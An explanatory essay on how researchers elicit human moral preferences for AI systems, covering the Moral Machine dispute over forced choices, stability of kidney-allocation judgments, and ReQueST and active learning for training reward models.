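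Making a case more familiar does not always change people's answers. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* (Carron, Blanc and Brigaud, 2022) set a dilemma in the pandemic its participants were living through. This more realistic version did not draw more utilitarian answers than the original. That is mild evidence against the third step of Machery's argument, though sacrificing somebody is still unfamiliar in a familiar setting. Dickinson's results also show that the answers are not mere noise, since the answers still predicted something after four years or more. But a person can be consistently wrong, so this stability doesn't resolve Machery's main worry.

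The defense has its own problem, which is that the feature trolley cases are best known for isolating may affect judgments more than behavior. That feature is close physical involvement, as in pushing a man instead of pulling a lever, and it has a large effect on judgments. But in *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on 438 participants, people redirected the shock about as often up close as from a distance. The Ugandan experiment tested the same contrast by having participants drag a photo of the single child into the path of the threat. People judged this less permissible than clicking a switch, but they did not do it significantly less often. Neither result shows that closeness has no effect on behavior, and dragging a photo is very different from pushing a man off a bridge.

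Defenders can fairly reply that their argument was only about judgment, and its fourth step still holds. But it doesn't follow that the feature will carry the same weight in a real decision, where other things are present too. Political scientists face the same difficulty when the effect of a candidate's sex depends on party and policies. In the shock experiment, the wish to be fair became important only after somebody had been hurt, so no comparison between two one-off dilemmas would have revealed it.

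## The Moral Machine: forced choices between crash victims

The Moral Machine website collected the largest set of answers to imaginary dilemmas, but it gave users no direct way to ask for fairness. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.6 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories.

The site opened in June 2016. It showed a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. If the car stayed on course, it would kill one group of up to five characters, and if it swerved, it would kill another. Users clicked the outcome they preferred. They couldn't mark the outcomes as equally bad or leave the choice to chance, and they could decline only by leaving the site.

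Each session had 13 crashes. Twelve compared two groups that differed in gender, age, fitness, social status, species or number, with two crashes for each attribute. The site also randomized which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. These nine dimensions allowed about 26 million different crashes.

Awad and colleagues calculated an AMCE, the average effect used in conjoint research, for each dimension. For age it was 49 points, meaning that younger characters' chance of survival was 49 points higher than older characters'. Each of these crashes involved a younger group and an older one, so the two chances add up to 100%, and users must have spared the younger group about 75% of the time. The last column below uses the same calculation.

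| Group that users spared more often | Effect (points) | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 60 | 80% |
| More characters over fewer | between 49 and 60 | 75–80% |
| Younger over older | 49 | 75% |
| Legal crossers over jaywalkers | 40 | 70% |
| Executives over homeless people | 30 | 65% |
| Fit people over large people | 20 | 60% |
| Women over men | 10 | 55% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 10 | 55% |
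| Those who survive if the car stays on course | 6 | 53% |

Most of these effects are rounded values from *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), which compares chatbots with the human results.

The answers followed patterns. For example, users in countries culturally closer to the United States tended to answer more like Americans (a correlation of 0.49). But the users chose to take part, and those who filled in a survey were mostly college-educated men in their twenties and thirties. Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the data as decisive. They also pointed out that the public's preference for sparing children conflicts with rules that a German ethics commission proposed in 2017, which forbid cars to distinguish between people by personal features such as age. They thought policymakers could reject this preference, but should expect a strong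 backlash the first time a car sacrificed a child.

### Adding a third option

A Moral Machine user who thinks cars should ignore gender still has to choose between the man and the woman. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this forced choice explained why users seemed to favor some people over others. They asked 2,352 people in the US and UK how to program self-driving cars, with one question for each Moral Machine dimension except humans versus pets. About half could choose only which group to kill and which to save. The others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

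With only two options, 87.7% chose to save women over men, but when equal treatment was offered as a third option, 97.9% chose it. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

In a second study, with 843 American participants, the third option was for cars to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) report the figures for age in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*.

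| Question | Chose "treat equally" (first study) | Chose to ignore the feature (second study) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Fitness | most common answer | 88.8% |
| Social status | most common answer | 84.7% |
| Age | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Obeying the law | most common answer | at most 46.9% |

The last figure is a maximum because 53.1% chose to spare people who obeyed the law.

Bigman and Gray say their two-option results closely match the Moral Machine's. Both sets of results favor saving women, but 87.7% saved women in their study, compared with about 55% on the website. Their question mentioned only gender, while Moral Machine users could also see who was crossing illegally and who would die if the car did nothing. A weak preference for women would decide the answer when only gender was mentioned, but other factors would often outweigh it on the website.

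In a third study, 993 people chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people would die, while the other's also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car won 89.9% of the votes. However, this was another forced choice, and neither car suited people who wanted to spare children but ignore gender and status.

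Bigman and Gray also ask what would happen if the Moral Machine made people choose between Black and white victims. The results might reveal a racial bias without showing that people want to share the road with cars programmed with that bias. Suppose users spare the white pedestrian 55% of the time. This could happen if 10% of them always spare the white pedestrian and the other 90% ignore race, sparing each pedestrian half the time. The AMCE would be 10 points, the same as for gender. If a developer then programmed cars to follow the majority, every car would kill the Black pedestrian every time, even though 90% of users had ignored race.

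The thought experiment shows that a preference measured in forced choices may not reflect what people want. It doesn't show that every such preference is a prejudice, and someone who thinks a child has more to lose than an 80-year-old will reject the comparison between age and race. People may also favor equal treatment in surveys because it is the respectable answer. Swiss voters looked less impartial in their secret ballots than in a poll, but there are no secret ballots on car software to provide a similar check.

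### The reply from the Moral Machine team

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), replying to Bigman and Gray, agreed that the way a question is asked can change the answer. They had relied on hypothetical choices because nobody could yet observe consumers choosing between cars programmed with different ethics. They thought their method and Bigman and Gray's might be measuring the same stable preferences in different ways, or drawing out different parts of preferences that people hadn't yet settled.

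They also pointed out that Moral Machine users could have ignored age. The two outcomes of every crash differed in at least one other way, so a user who thought cars should ignore age could decide on other grounds. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared.

This argument limits how many users could have ignored age. People who ignore age spare the younger group about half the time, which adds nothing to the effect, while people who always spare the younger group add the full 100 points. An effect of 49 points therefore means that people who gave some weight to age made at least 49% of the decisions, and people who ignored it made at most 51%. That is well below the 77.3% who asked for equal treatment, though the samples were different. The Moral Machine's result for gender is compatible with up to about 90% of users ignoring gender completely, which is close to what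 Bigman and Gray found by asking people.

Awad and colleagues also objected that the third option, "treat equally", did not mention killing, while the first two options in each question specified whom to kill. They suggested that the third option could equally validly be described as having the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray's second study used wording somewhere between these two, and the share choosing the third option fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions.

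The published figures show that those large falls must have been on age, which dropped by 16 points, and on three of the four questions about the law, passengers, numbers and swerving. For gender, the share fell by only 5 points. For fitness and status, it was still 88.8% and 84.7% in the second study, so a fall of 16 points would mean it had started above 100%. The second study also recruited from a different online panel, so the new wording may not explain all of the falls. But the wording clearly had little effect on the results for gender, fitness and status.

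Finally, Awad and colleagues reported previously unpublished data from a page that users could open after judging 13 crashes. It had nine sliders for setting how much each dimension should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the most common setting was equality for gender and fitness, but not for age, number, species or obeying the law. The sliders clearly conflicted with the earlier choices only on social status, where users had favored executives in the crashes but set the slider to equality. Awad and colleagues concluded that these users would probably be unhappy if cars acted on the bias in their choices.

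The sliders are weaker evidence on age than they look, because each one started at an estimate of the user's own preference from the crashes, not at the midpoint. Users may have adjusted too little, as people seem to have done when pricing Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets. A user who wanted equality also had to find an unlabeled midpoint. Awad and colleagues ran a second analysis on only the people who had moved each slider, but those people's sliders had also started at estimates of their own preferences. The result for status is more convincing because users moved that slider away from their earlier choices.

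So both teams' evidence suggests that most people don't want cars to consider gender, fitness or status. It also suggests that most people want cars to save the larger group, as the original experiment found. Age is still in dispute, and Bigman and Gray's claim that people overwhelmingly want cars to ignore it is too strong.

### What equal treatment might mean

A car that must hit either a man or a woman can't avoid the choice by treating them equally. Paulo and colleagues therefore prefer the term "impartiality", which means only that certain facts about the victims don't influence the decision. An impartial car needs another rule to decide whom to hit.

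Suppose the car is heading for a woman and can save her only by swerving into a man. If its rule is to stay on course, the woman dies. The rule is impartial because it ignores gender, but it gives her no chance of surviving. If the car chooses at random, each person has an even chance of surviving. It could also alternate, killing the woman in this crash and a man in the next one like it.

These rules can conflict with the wish to save more lives. In another of their examples, a car will kill a mother and her child unless it swerves left, which kills only the child, or right, which kills only the mother. Staying on course is impartial but kills both, and a random choice among all three options could do the same. The sensible rule is to exclude staying on course and then choose at random between the other two.

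Paulo and colleagues tested the rules on 102 people. Each person answered nine questions that included an impartial third option, which was to stay on course, choose at random or alternate. People chose the impartial option 76% of the time when it was to stay on course, 67% when it was to choose at random and 61% when it was to alternate. They chose it 90% of the time when the potential victims differed in gender and 74% when they differed in status (a doctor or a homeless person), but only 41% when they differed in age.

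These options made the deaths clear. The one for alternating, for example, mentioned killing twice. The complaint about loaded wording is therefore weak for gender, where the neutral option drew 98%, 93% and 90% under three different wordings. It is much stronger for age, where the figures were 77%, 61% and 41%. The last figure came from 102 participants and could easily be off by 10 points, but even 51% would be far below 77%. The studies also differed in their participants and in what the neutral option required the car to do, so wording may not be the only cause of the differences.

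The popularity of staying on course is surprising. Moral Machine users could have followed that rule by never letting the car swerve, but few can have done so, since they kept the car on course in only about 53% of decisions. Perhaps people don't think of staying on course as a neutral rule until someone offers it as one.

### One crash or every crash

The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques, in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, thinks there is a more fundamental problem than a missing option. "An algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy", she writes. A driver who swerves away from a child and kills an old man makes that choice once, while a developer who programs it makes it for every car, and people will change their behavior in response.

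Jaques imagines a supermarket parking lot full of cars that protect children at the expense of the old. Children could run about safely, but the elderly could no longer shop there. If cars swerved onto the sidewalk to avoid people in the street, everyone would be safer walking in the street than on the sidewalk. A rule that sacrificed jaywalkers would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking. She wants designers to ask what kind of world a rule would create. That question also allows for remedies that Moral Machine users could not choose, such as guardrails and better crossings.

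She adds that the website encouraged bias by telling users little about the victims except things like fitness, occupation or homelessness. Since users had to choose, they would base their choices on those details.

The parking lot example is exaggerated. The rule would apply only when a car couldn't avoid hitting somebody, and a car in a parking lot can usually stop, so an old person's daily risk would hardly change. But people may object to a rule that always sacrifices the same group, however rarely it applies. Paulo and colleagues cite experiments by Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara in which cars programmed to kill a particular group outraged people even when they didn't favor that group.

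But asking about policy doesn't guarantee the answers Jaques wants. Bigman and Gray asked how cars should be programmed in general, and a small majority in the second study still wanted to spare the law-abiding. Most of them probably hadn't considered what the rule would mean for jaywalkers, because a one-sentence question gives people little reason to. Others may have considered it and decided the rule was fair, since people can usually avoid jaywalking.

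Age also differs from gender and status as a basis for policy. Anyone who lives long enough is young and then old, so a rule favoring the young would help and harm the same people at different times, unlike a rule favoring women or executives. This may be partly why people are less settled about age.

### Scoring machines against the forced answers

Researchers have nevertheless used the forced choices as a standard for machines. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes an automated decision rule learned from 18.3 million Moral Machine comparisons. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, scored 75 configurations of language models on their "alignment with human preferences" and found that larger models generally matched the human results more closely. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral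 Gradients* (2026) audits robots using national profiles from the Moral Machine, which include each country's preference for sparing people of higher status.

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that this practice treats survey data as a proxy for moral facts. The scores may also be a poor guide to what the public wants. Takemoto treats the nine effects as coordinates and measures the straight-line distance between a model's effects and the human ones. Suppose a model matches people exactly on everything else but ignores gender, fitness and status. Using the rounded effects, its distance is:

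√(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.37

If the model also ignores age, the distance rises to 0.62. The closest of the 52 models in the 2024 study had a distance of about 0.6. A model would therefore score worse for following the rule that most of Bigman and Gray's participants asked for, and would score no better than a model that already existed in 2024.

### Tie-breakers and rules

The forced answers about gender probably showed accurately that most people leaned toward saving a woman over a man when they had to choose. But almost nobody wanted cars to use that preference as a rule. Most of Paulo and colleagues' participants didn't want it used even to break a tie, and preferred to let chance decide or leave the car on course.

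Training a reward model on the forced answers would turn the tie-breaker into a strong preference. If 87.7% choose to save women, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of ln(0.877 / 0.123), or 1.96, nearly as large as the 2.20 for the warm reply that nine in ten labelers preferred. If the developer instead allows ties and counts each as half a vote for each side, as Christiano and colleagues did, the gap nearly disappears. With 97.9% choosing equal treatment, women get at most 51.05% of the votes, and the gap is at most 0.04.

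Like Moral Machine users, labelers whose scale has no midpoint must pick one of two options. If two replies are equally good but one uses a slightly more pleasant phrase, nearly all labelers may choose that one, and the chatbot will learn to use the phrase everywhere.

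## Kidney patients: the same comparison asked ten times

A preference too weak to serve as a rule may still be useful for breaking ties, and kidney exchanges have many ties. In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are incompatible with them. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Sometimes several sets tie for the most transplants but include different patients, and the standard algorithm picks one arbitrarily.

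Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, developed a way to base choices between kidney patients on the public's moral judgments. They asked 100 people which facts about patients an allocation policy should consider. The most common answers were age, health habits such as drinking, and general health. Another 289 people then judged every pair of eight invented patients. These patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94% of comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer won 6%.

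Freedman and colleagues turned the answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model and used the scores only to break ties. In simulations, patients of the top type still got a match nearly twice as often as patients of the bottom type. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, almost the same patients got kidneys, so the exact scores hardly mattered.

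Exact weights matter more in a system that adds them up. The US now ranks lung patients by a weighted sum of their attributes and may do the same for heart patients, according to *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026). Freedman and colleagues called their study a proof of concept and advised against using its weights in a real exchange. Their participants judged each pair only once, so the study can't show whether their answers would have been the same a week later.

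### Ten sessions in two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same questions repeatedly. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for a second, and invited them to ten online sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of invented patients. Most pairs were random, but six appeared in every session, and the second study showed those six twice per session. The researchers shuffled the sides and the order of the attributes to make repeated pairs harder to recognize. They analyzed only people who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

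This is one of the repeated pairs from the second study:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly hours of work after transplant | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | underweight | obese |

People chose patient A 52.9% of the time, so the group was almost evenly divided. Individuals were much more consistent, giving their own more common answer 86.4% of the time on average, a figure that Boerstler and colleagues call stability. Fifteen people chose the same patient every time, while four had a stability below 60%. Those four may have been guessing, because flipping a coin 20 times would give a stability of about 59% on average.

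In the second study, stability was 86% and 88% on the other two controversial pairs and between 99.0% and 99.6% on the three uncontroversial ones. Boerstler and colleagues report that answers on controversial pairs changed 10–18% of the time on average across the two studies, but their figures for individual pairs range only from 10% to 14%.

A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found similar rates among 404 people who had completed three to five sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair.

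### Why people switch

There are at least four possible reasons for a changed answer, and each should leave a different pattern in the data:

| Reason | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Random slips | People switch about as often on easy pairs as on hard ones |
| A near tie | People switch mostly when their other answers imply that the two patients are about equal |
| A change of mind | People give one answer for several sessions, then the other from then on |
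| No settled view | The weight a person gives each attribute keeps changing and never settles |

Accidentally pressing the wrong button can explain few of the unusual answers. If people had done this often, they would also have done it on the uncontroversial pairs, where they departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time. The second study also asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. People didn't rush their unusual answers either. On the pair above, these took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for usual answers.

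Misreading is harder to rule out. One uncontroversial pair also differed on all five attributes, but four of them favored the same patient, so someone who misread one attribute would probably still have given their usual answer.

The evidence for near ties is stronger. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave each attribute and used these weights to score both patients. On controversial pairs, people whose scores for the two patients were further apart switched less (a rank correlation of 0.54). This result is partly circular, because the estimates used all of a person's answers, including the inconsistent ones. But Keswani and colleagues estimated the weights only from the other pairs and also found more switching when the scores were close.

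A near tie can make people switch even if there is nothing wrong with their values. Suppose someone gives a patient one point for each year of life gained, two for each year of waiting and six for having a dependent, and ignores work and weight:

Patient A: 10 + (2 × 5) + 6 = 26

Patient B: 20 + (2 × 3) + 0 = 26

This person has definite values and applies them correctly, but gives the two patients equal scores, and the survey still requires a choice. If they always break ties by choosing the patient on the left, they will seem to change their mind about half the time, because the researchers shuffled the sides. If the scores differ by a point or two, a passing thought may change the choice.

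McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested what happens when people don't have to choose. They gave 15 kidney comparisons to 62 people who could answer "flip a coin" and to 60 who could not. The first group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers (30%). If those had all been exact ties, the second group would have split evenly on them, and the less popular patients would have received about 23% of the second group's votes, but they received 17%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin picked the more popular patient about 70% of the time when they had to choose. Many of them probably had a slight preference but didn't want it to decide who got a kidney. McElfresh and colleagues mention other possible reasons for indecision, such as disliking both options or not wanting to "play god".

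There is less evidence that people changed their minds. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, only about six points more than models of two different people. Even for a simulated person who always followed the same rule, the models agreed on only 88.6% of pairs, because one session has too few answers to identify the rule exactly. Compared with that benchmark, real people fell about nine points short of perfect consistency.

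Boerstler and colleagues take the nine points as evidence that people changed how they decided. But the simulated person never wavered over a close pair, and a real person with fixed values who did waver would also produce models that disagree more. Wavering alone would not make sessions further apart in time disagree more, so checking for that pattern is more informative. Keswani and colleagues found it, but only slightly (a correlation of −0.12 between agreement and time).

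People also seem to change their answers about as often within minutes as over two weeks. Based on the figures for the pair above, two answers from the same person would differ about 20% of the time. In the conjoint experiments that Clayton and colleagues reran, people changed 23% of their answers within a single survey. The questions were very different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Keswani and colleagues split their participants at the median by how stable their answers were, and again by how stable the models fitted to those answers were. The 153 people in the less stable half on both measures used the most attributes, and the weight they gave each one kept shifting. These people may not have formed a view yet, or they may have judged each case separately.

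Dividing a group at the median always puts half of it on the "unstable" side, so these results don't show how many people lack a view. The measure of shifting weights adds up the changes from one session to the next, so it rises even if a person's weights only fluctuate around a fixed value. Near ties probably explain much of the switching, but Keswani and colleagues are right that choices alone seldom show why a particular person switched.

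### What people said about their choices

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney patients. They used two of the controversial pairs from Boerstler and colleagues, including a version of the one shown above. Twelve people chose patient A. One of them thought the pros and cons canceled out, so chose whoever had waited longer. Another imagined that ten more years would let A's child reach adulthood, but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." One person chose patient B because B would gain more years, but did so "in a spot of indecisiveness".

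The interviewers gave only the number of dependents, so the child was an assumption. Someone who pictures a young child one day and an elderly parent another may choose differently without any change in values. Several participants said they needed more information about the patients and might change their answer if they had it.

Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the interview, including two who, when asked for their reasons, changed their view on whether dependents should count. Six people were unsure of some of their judgments. This supports the idea that some people form their views while answering, though the interviewers had deliberately chosen pairs that people found hard.

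Many simple preference models are linear, meaning they multiply each attribute by a fixed weight and add the results. But half the participants in the interviews used thresholds or other nonlinear rules. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. One of them, comparing one child losing a parent with two children losing one, said "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Others counted children only if they were young, or looked at a second attribute only if the patients were close on the first.

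Such rules can make a linear model wrong about a consistent person. Suppose someone gives six points for having any dependents and one point for each year of life gained. A linear model might approximate this with two points per dependent and one per year. Now compare a patient who has three dependents with a patient who has one dependent but would gain three more years. The model ranks the first patient higher by one point, because two extra dependents add four points and the years subtract three. The person gives both patients the same six points for dependents, so they prefer the second by three.

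Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built models that can represent such rules. Each model first transforms the attributes, for example by recording only whether a patient has dependents and not how many, and then compares the patients. These models predicted kidney choices at least as well as earlier models did, which is some evidence that people's explanations describe how they really choose. But if models with different rules can predict about equally well, accurate predictions don't show that a model has captured someone's reasons.

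### Stable answers can still be wrong

In the study of 404 people, those with the most stable answers used few attributes and relied increasingly on their favorite one over the sessions. But at the end, they rated more attributes as important than their choices reflected. The mismatch between the weights people reported and the weights fitted to their choices was largest in this group, although the difference between groups was only borderline significant.

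Keswani and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have grown tired and taken a shortcut. Either would produce high stability. Someone who always chose the patient with more years to gain, just to finish sooner, would score 100% on stability.

People can also make the same factual mistake each time they answer. Freedman and colleagues' participants had to guess how dangerous skin cancer in remission is, and someone who overestimated the danger would have given those patients too little priority every time. Nor can these studies show whether people would make the same choices for real patients, since none of the answers decided who got a kidney.

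### Asking the most informative questions

Christiano and colleagues tried to pick the most informative pairs, a method called active learning. These tend to be pairs that the current model scores as nearly equal, and people change their answers most often on such pairs.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested the method on simulated people. When a person's weights were fixed and only close choices were unreliable, the better of two active methods learned faster than random questioning. It generally lost this advantage when the weights varied from question to question. It could do worse than random questioning with ten attributes if the person's weights changed after 20 or 30 questions, because it had chosen its questions from answers that were now out of date. It also helped little when people used rules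 very different from those the model could represent, as many of the interviewees did.

The reason for a switch also affects which answer a developer should use. If someone reconsidered and changed their mind, the later answer is probably better. If they were tired by the later session, the earlier answer may be better. If the patients were nearly tied, the developer should record a tie instead of looking for the true answer. A developer whose labelers score the same chatbot reply differently on two occasions has the same problem, and can't tell the reason from the scores alone.

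## ReQueST: training an agent on behavior that never happened

The best argument for asking people unusual questions, even if their answers are less stable, comes from Reddy and colleagues' example of a train driver. If a developer starts out thinking that the driver is equally likely to be a consequentialist or a deontologist, a million ordinary cases will leave the odds at 50–50, because both would act the same way in all of them. One true answer about the unusual case, with many people ahead and a few on the other track, tells the developer which one the driver is.

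The argument still holds if people sometimes answer wrongly. Suppose they give the wrong answer to the unusual case 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, a developer who keeps asking about similar cases needs about four answers on average to become 99% sure which kind of driver this is. At an error rate of 40%, it takes about 60 answers. Ordinary questions could not identify the kind of driver, no matter how many the developer asked.

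Reddy and colleagues built ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), a method that generates such cases instead of waiting for them to occur.

### How to invent a question

The researchers first record a program acting at random in the training environment, which may be a video game. From the recordings they train a model of the environment, which predicts what will follow any action and estimates how probable a whole sequence of events is. They call such a sequence a trajectory and write it τ (here τ is not a mistake rate). Then they repeat four steps:

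1. Use the environment model to invent trajectories. Nothing happens in the environment itself.
2. Ask a user to label every step of each trajectory good, unsafe or neutral.
3. Retrain the reward model on all the labels so far.
4. Stop when the user is satisfied with what the reward model scores as good and bad.

After that, the agent enters the real environment. It plans by predicting the results of its actions with the environment model and scoring them with the reward model. In one task, a good step was worth 1 point, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. A step with an 80% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe would score 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 on average, slightly worse than a neutral step.

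The method invents trajectories with four different aims. The examples come from a car-racing game:

| Aim | Reason for asking | What the user saw |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest uncertainty | Several copies of the reward model disagree, so a label will probably change its predictions | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Highest predicted reward | The reward model may be mistaking bad behavior for good | The car drives down the road and takes a turn |
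| Lowest predicted reward | Dangerous behavior is rare in ordinary data | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Greatest novelty | The labels so far cover nothing similar | The car stays still |

For each aim, a function J(τ) measures how well a trajectory serves it, and ReQueST looks for the trajectory that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the trajectory's probability according to the environment model. The number λ (lambda) sets how much realism counts. Suppose a realistic trajectory has a J of 1 and a probability of 1 in 100, while a bizarre one has a J of 3 and a probability of 1 in 10,000. With λ at 0.1, they score 0.54 and 2.08, so the user sees the bizarre one. With λ at 1, they score −3.6 and −6.2, so the user sees the realistic one.

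### What the simulations found

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks: recognizing handwritten digits, steering a dot around a square, and the racing game. They compared it with methods that used only questions about things that had happened in the training environment.

The steering task had a goal to reach and a trap to avoid. In training the agent started far from the trap and almost never encountered it, but in the test it started near it. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe position, and its agent never entered one. The rival methods' reward models detected none, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

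The queries also exposed a mistake before it could do any harm. The first examples showed neutral positions in the lower left and good ones farther up and to the right, inside the goal. The reward model extrapolated from these and predicted higher rewards farther in that direction. So when ReQueST invented the behavior with the highest predicted reward, that behavior went past the goal to the upper right corner. The user labeled this neutral, which corrected the reward model.

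The 75% figure doesn't show how often ordinary questions miss a danger, because the researchers designed the task so that ordinary experience wouldn't reveal this one. They also gave ReQueST an advantage on the digit task by training the model that generated its images on all ten digits, while the rival methods could use questions only about 5 to 9 and were then tested on 0 to 4. When a rival could use random examples from the same model, ReQueST's only advantage on digits and steering was that it learned faster, but it still did clearly better at racing.

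When the test conditions for digits and steering matched those in training, ReQueST did no better than the methods that asked about real events, and sometimes did worse. So asking about bizarre cases seems worthwhile mainly when a system will be used in situations that didn't occur in training.

The best value of λ varied in the same way. Unrealistic queries were essential in the steering task, and moderately unrealistic ones worked best for digits. In the racing game, where training and test conditions were the same, the best queries were plausible under the environment model. At first the method produced incomprehensible driving sequences even when λ was high, so the researchers had to start each sequence from a real moment in the game. Invented cases can still be useful when they are realistic. ReQueST beat its rivals at racing because they rarely left the road and so collected few examples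 of going off it.

### Users who always knew the answer

All the users were simulated. In the steering and racing tasks, a program looked up the true category of each step. For digits, the "user" was a classifier trained on all the labeled images. Some of the invented images looked like a blend of two digits, and a person might reasonably have refused to pick one, but the classifier had to answer. The results show how valuable true answers to odd questions would be, but they aren't evidence that people can give them.

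That matters more for values than for traps. A reward model may be uncertain about a position in the square even though anyone looking at the picture would know the answer. Reddy and colleagues distinguish such cases from "genuinely ambiguous" ones, and suggest that users could stop when they see only the second kind. The train dilemma may well be ambiguous to the user too. In the experiment with real shocks, about a third of people chose differently when they faced the same decision again.

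The estimate of 60 questions also relies on errors being independent, so it doesn't hold if most people give the respectable answer to an unusual question instead of the one they believe.

### The same method with human contractors

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated users with people. Their agent had to collect three apples in an arena, either without falling off the edge or without touching certain red blocks. One apple was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button.

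Twenty contractors explored the arena for a total of 160 hours to provide data for the environment model. Labeling took only about 10 hours over two rounds, each done by a single contractor. The contractor watched short invented videos and drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. The first 500 videos showed random actions, and the other 200 showed behavior that the reward model scored especially high or low.

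In the arena with the edge, ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than standard reinforcement learning. The standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. With ReQueST, the only falls during training happened when contractors made mistakes while exploring. However, the standard agent eventually collected all three apples, while the ReQueST agent collected two on average.

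The labels were usable but far from perfect. To find bad ones, Rahtz and colleagues trained a small reward model on the curves, ranked the curves by how poorly they matched its predictions, corrected the worst and repeated the process until they found no more problems. Even then, curves for similar situations differed in height from one video to another. They blame this partly on carelessness but mostly on the difficulty of judging distances in blurry video, where apples sometimes appeared and disappeared. More labels might not have helped, since the agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 curves.

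This way of finding mistakes makes sense for distances, because there is a right answer. It would be riskier for moral judgments, where a label that fits badly with the others may be a sincere minority opinion. The method would also miss an error shared by all the labels, because they would still fit together.

The contractors also weren't reporting their own values. Their instructions were to draw the curve at 2.5 when an apple was far away, 5 when it was close, 10 when it was very close, and −10 as soon as the agent got too near the edge. In Coyne's terms, they were extending the designers' judgment to new cases. The experiment shows that people can apply a clear rule to invented events well enough to train an agent, but someone judging a runaway train has no such rule.

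### Choosing which replies to compare

Chatbot developers also have to choose which comparisons to ask people about, because they can generate far more replies than people can compare. They can edit a reply to create a pair, but most recent work on active selection uses replies that models have already written.

One approach looks for near ties. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the idea that these are the most ambiguous pairs and therefore the most informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share P of people prefer reply A, one answer carries P × (1 − P) units of information about the gap between the two rewards. That is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 for a 90–10 split, so an answer about the evenly split pair gives nearly three times as much information.

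This holds only if people answer both kinds of pair equally carefully. If 40% of answers on the near tie are coin flips and none on the clear pair are, the near tie's information falls to 0.25 × 0.6², or 0.09, and its advantage over the clear pair disappears.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, got better results from the opposite approach. For each prompt they collected replies from 30 language models, predicted how good each reply was and how uncertain that prediction was, and selected one pair for labeling. They compared several ways of selecting it. The table gives the improvement over the untrained starting point, first for a chatbot trained directly on the labeled pairs and then for a reward model:

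| How they chose the pair | Chatbot, average of four tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs made the chatbot worse than choosing at random. It made the reward model slightly better, but by just under the 0.02 that the researchers count as meaningful. Pairs with a large gap in quality worked well for both, and matched or beat earlier methods with as little as one-sixth of the data. Melikidze and colleagues think these pairs give a clearer signal than pairs of similarly strong answers.

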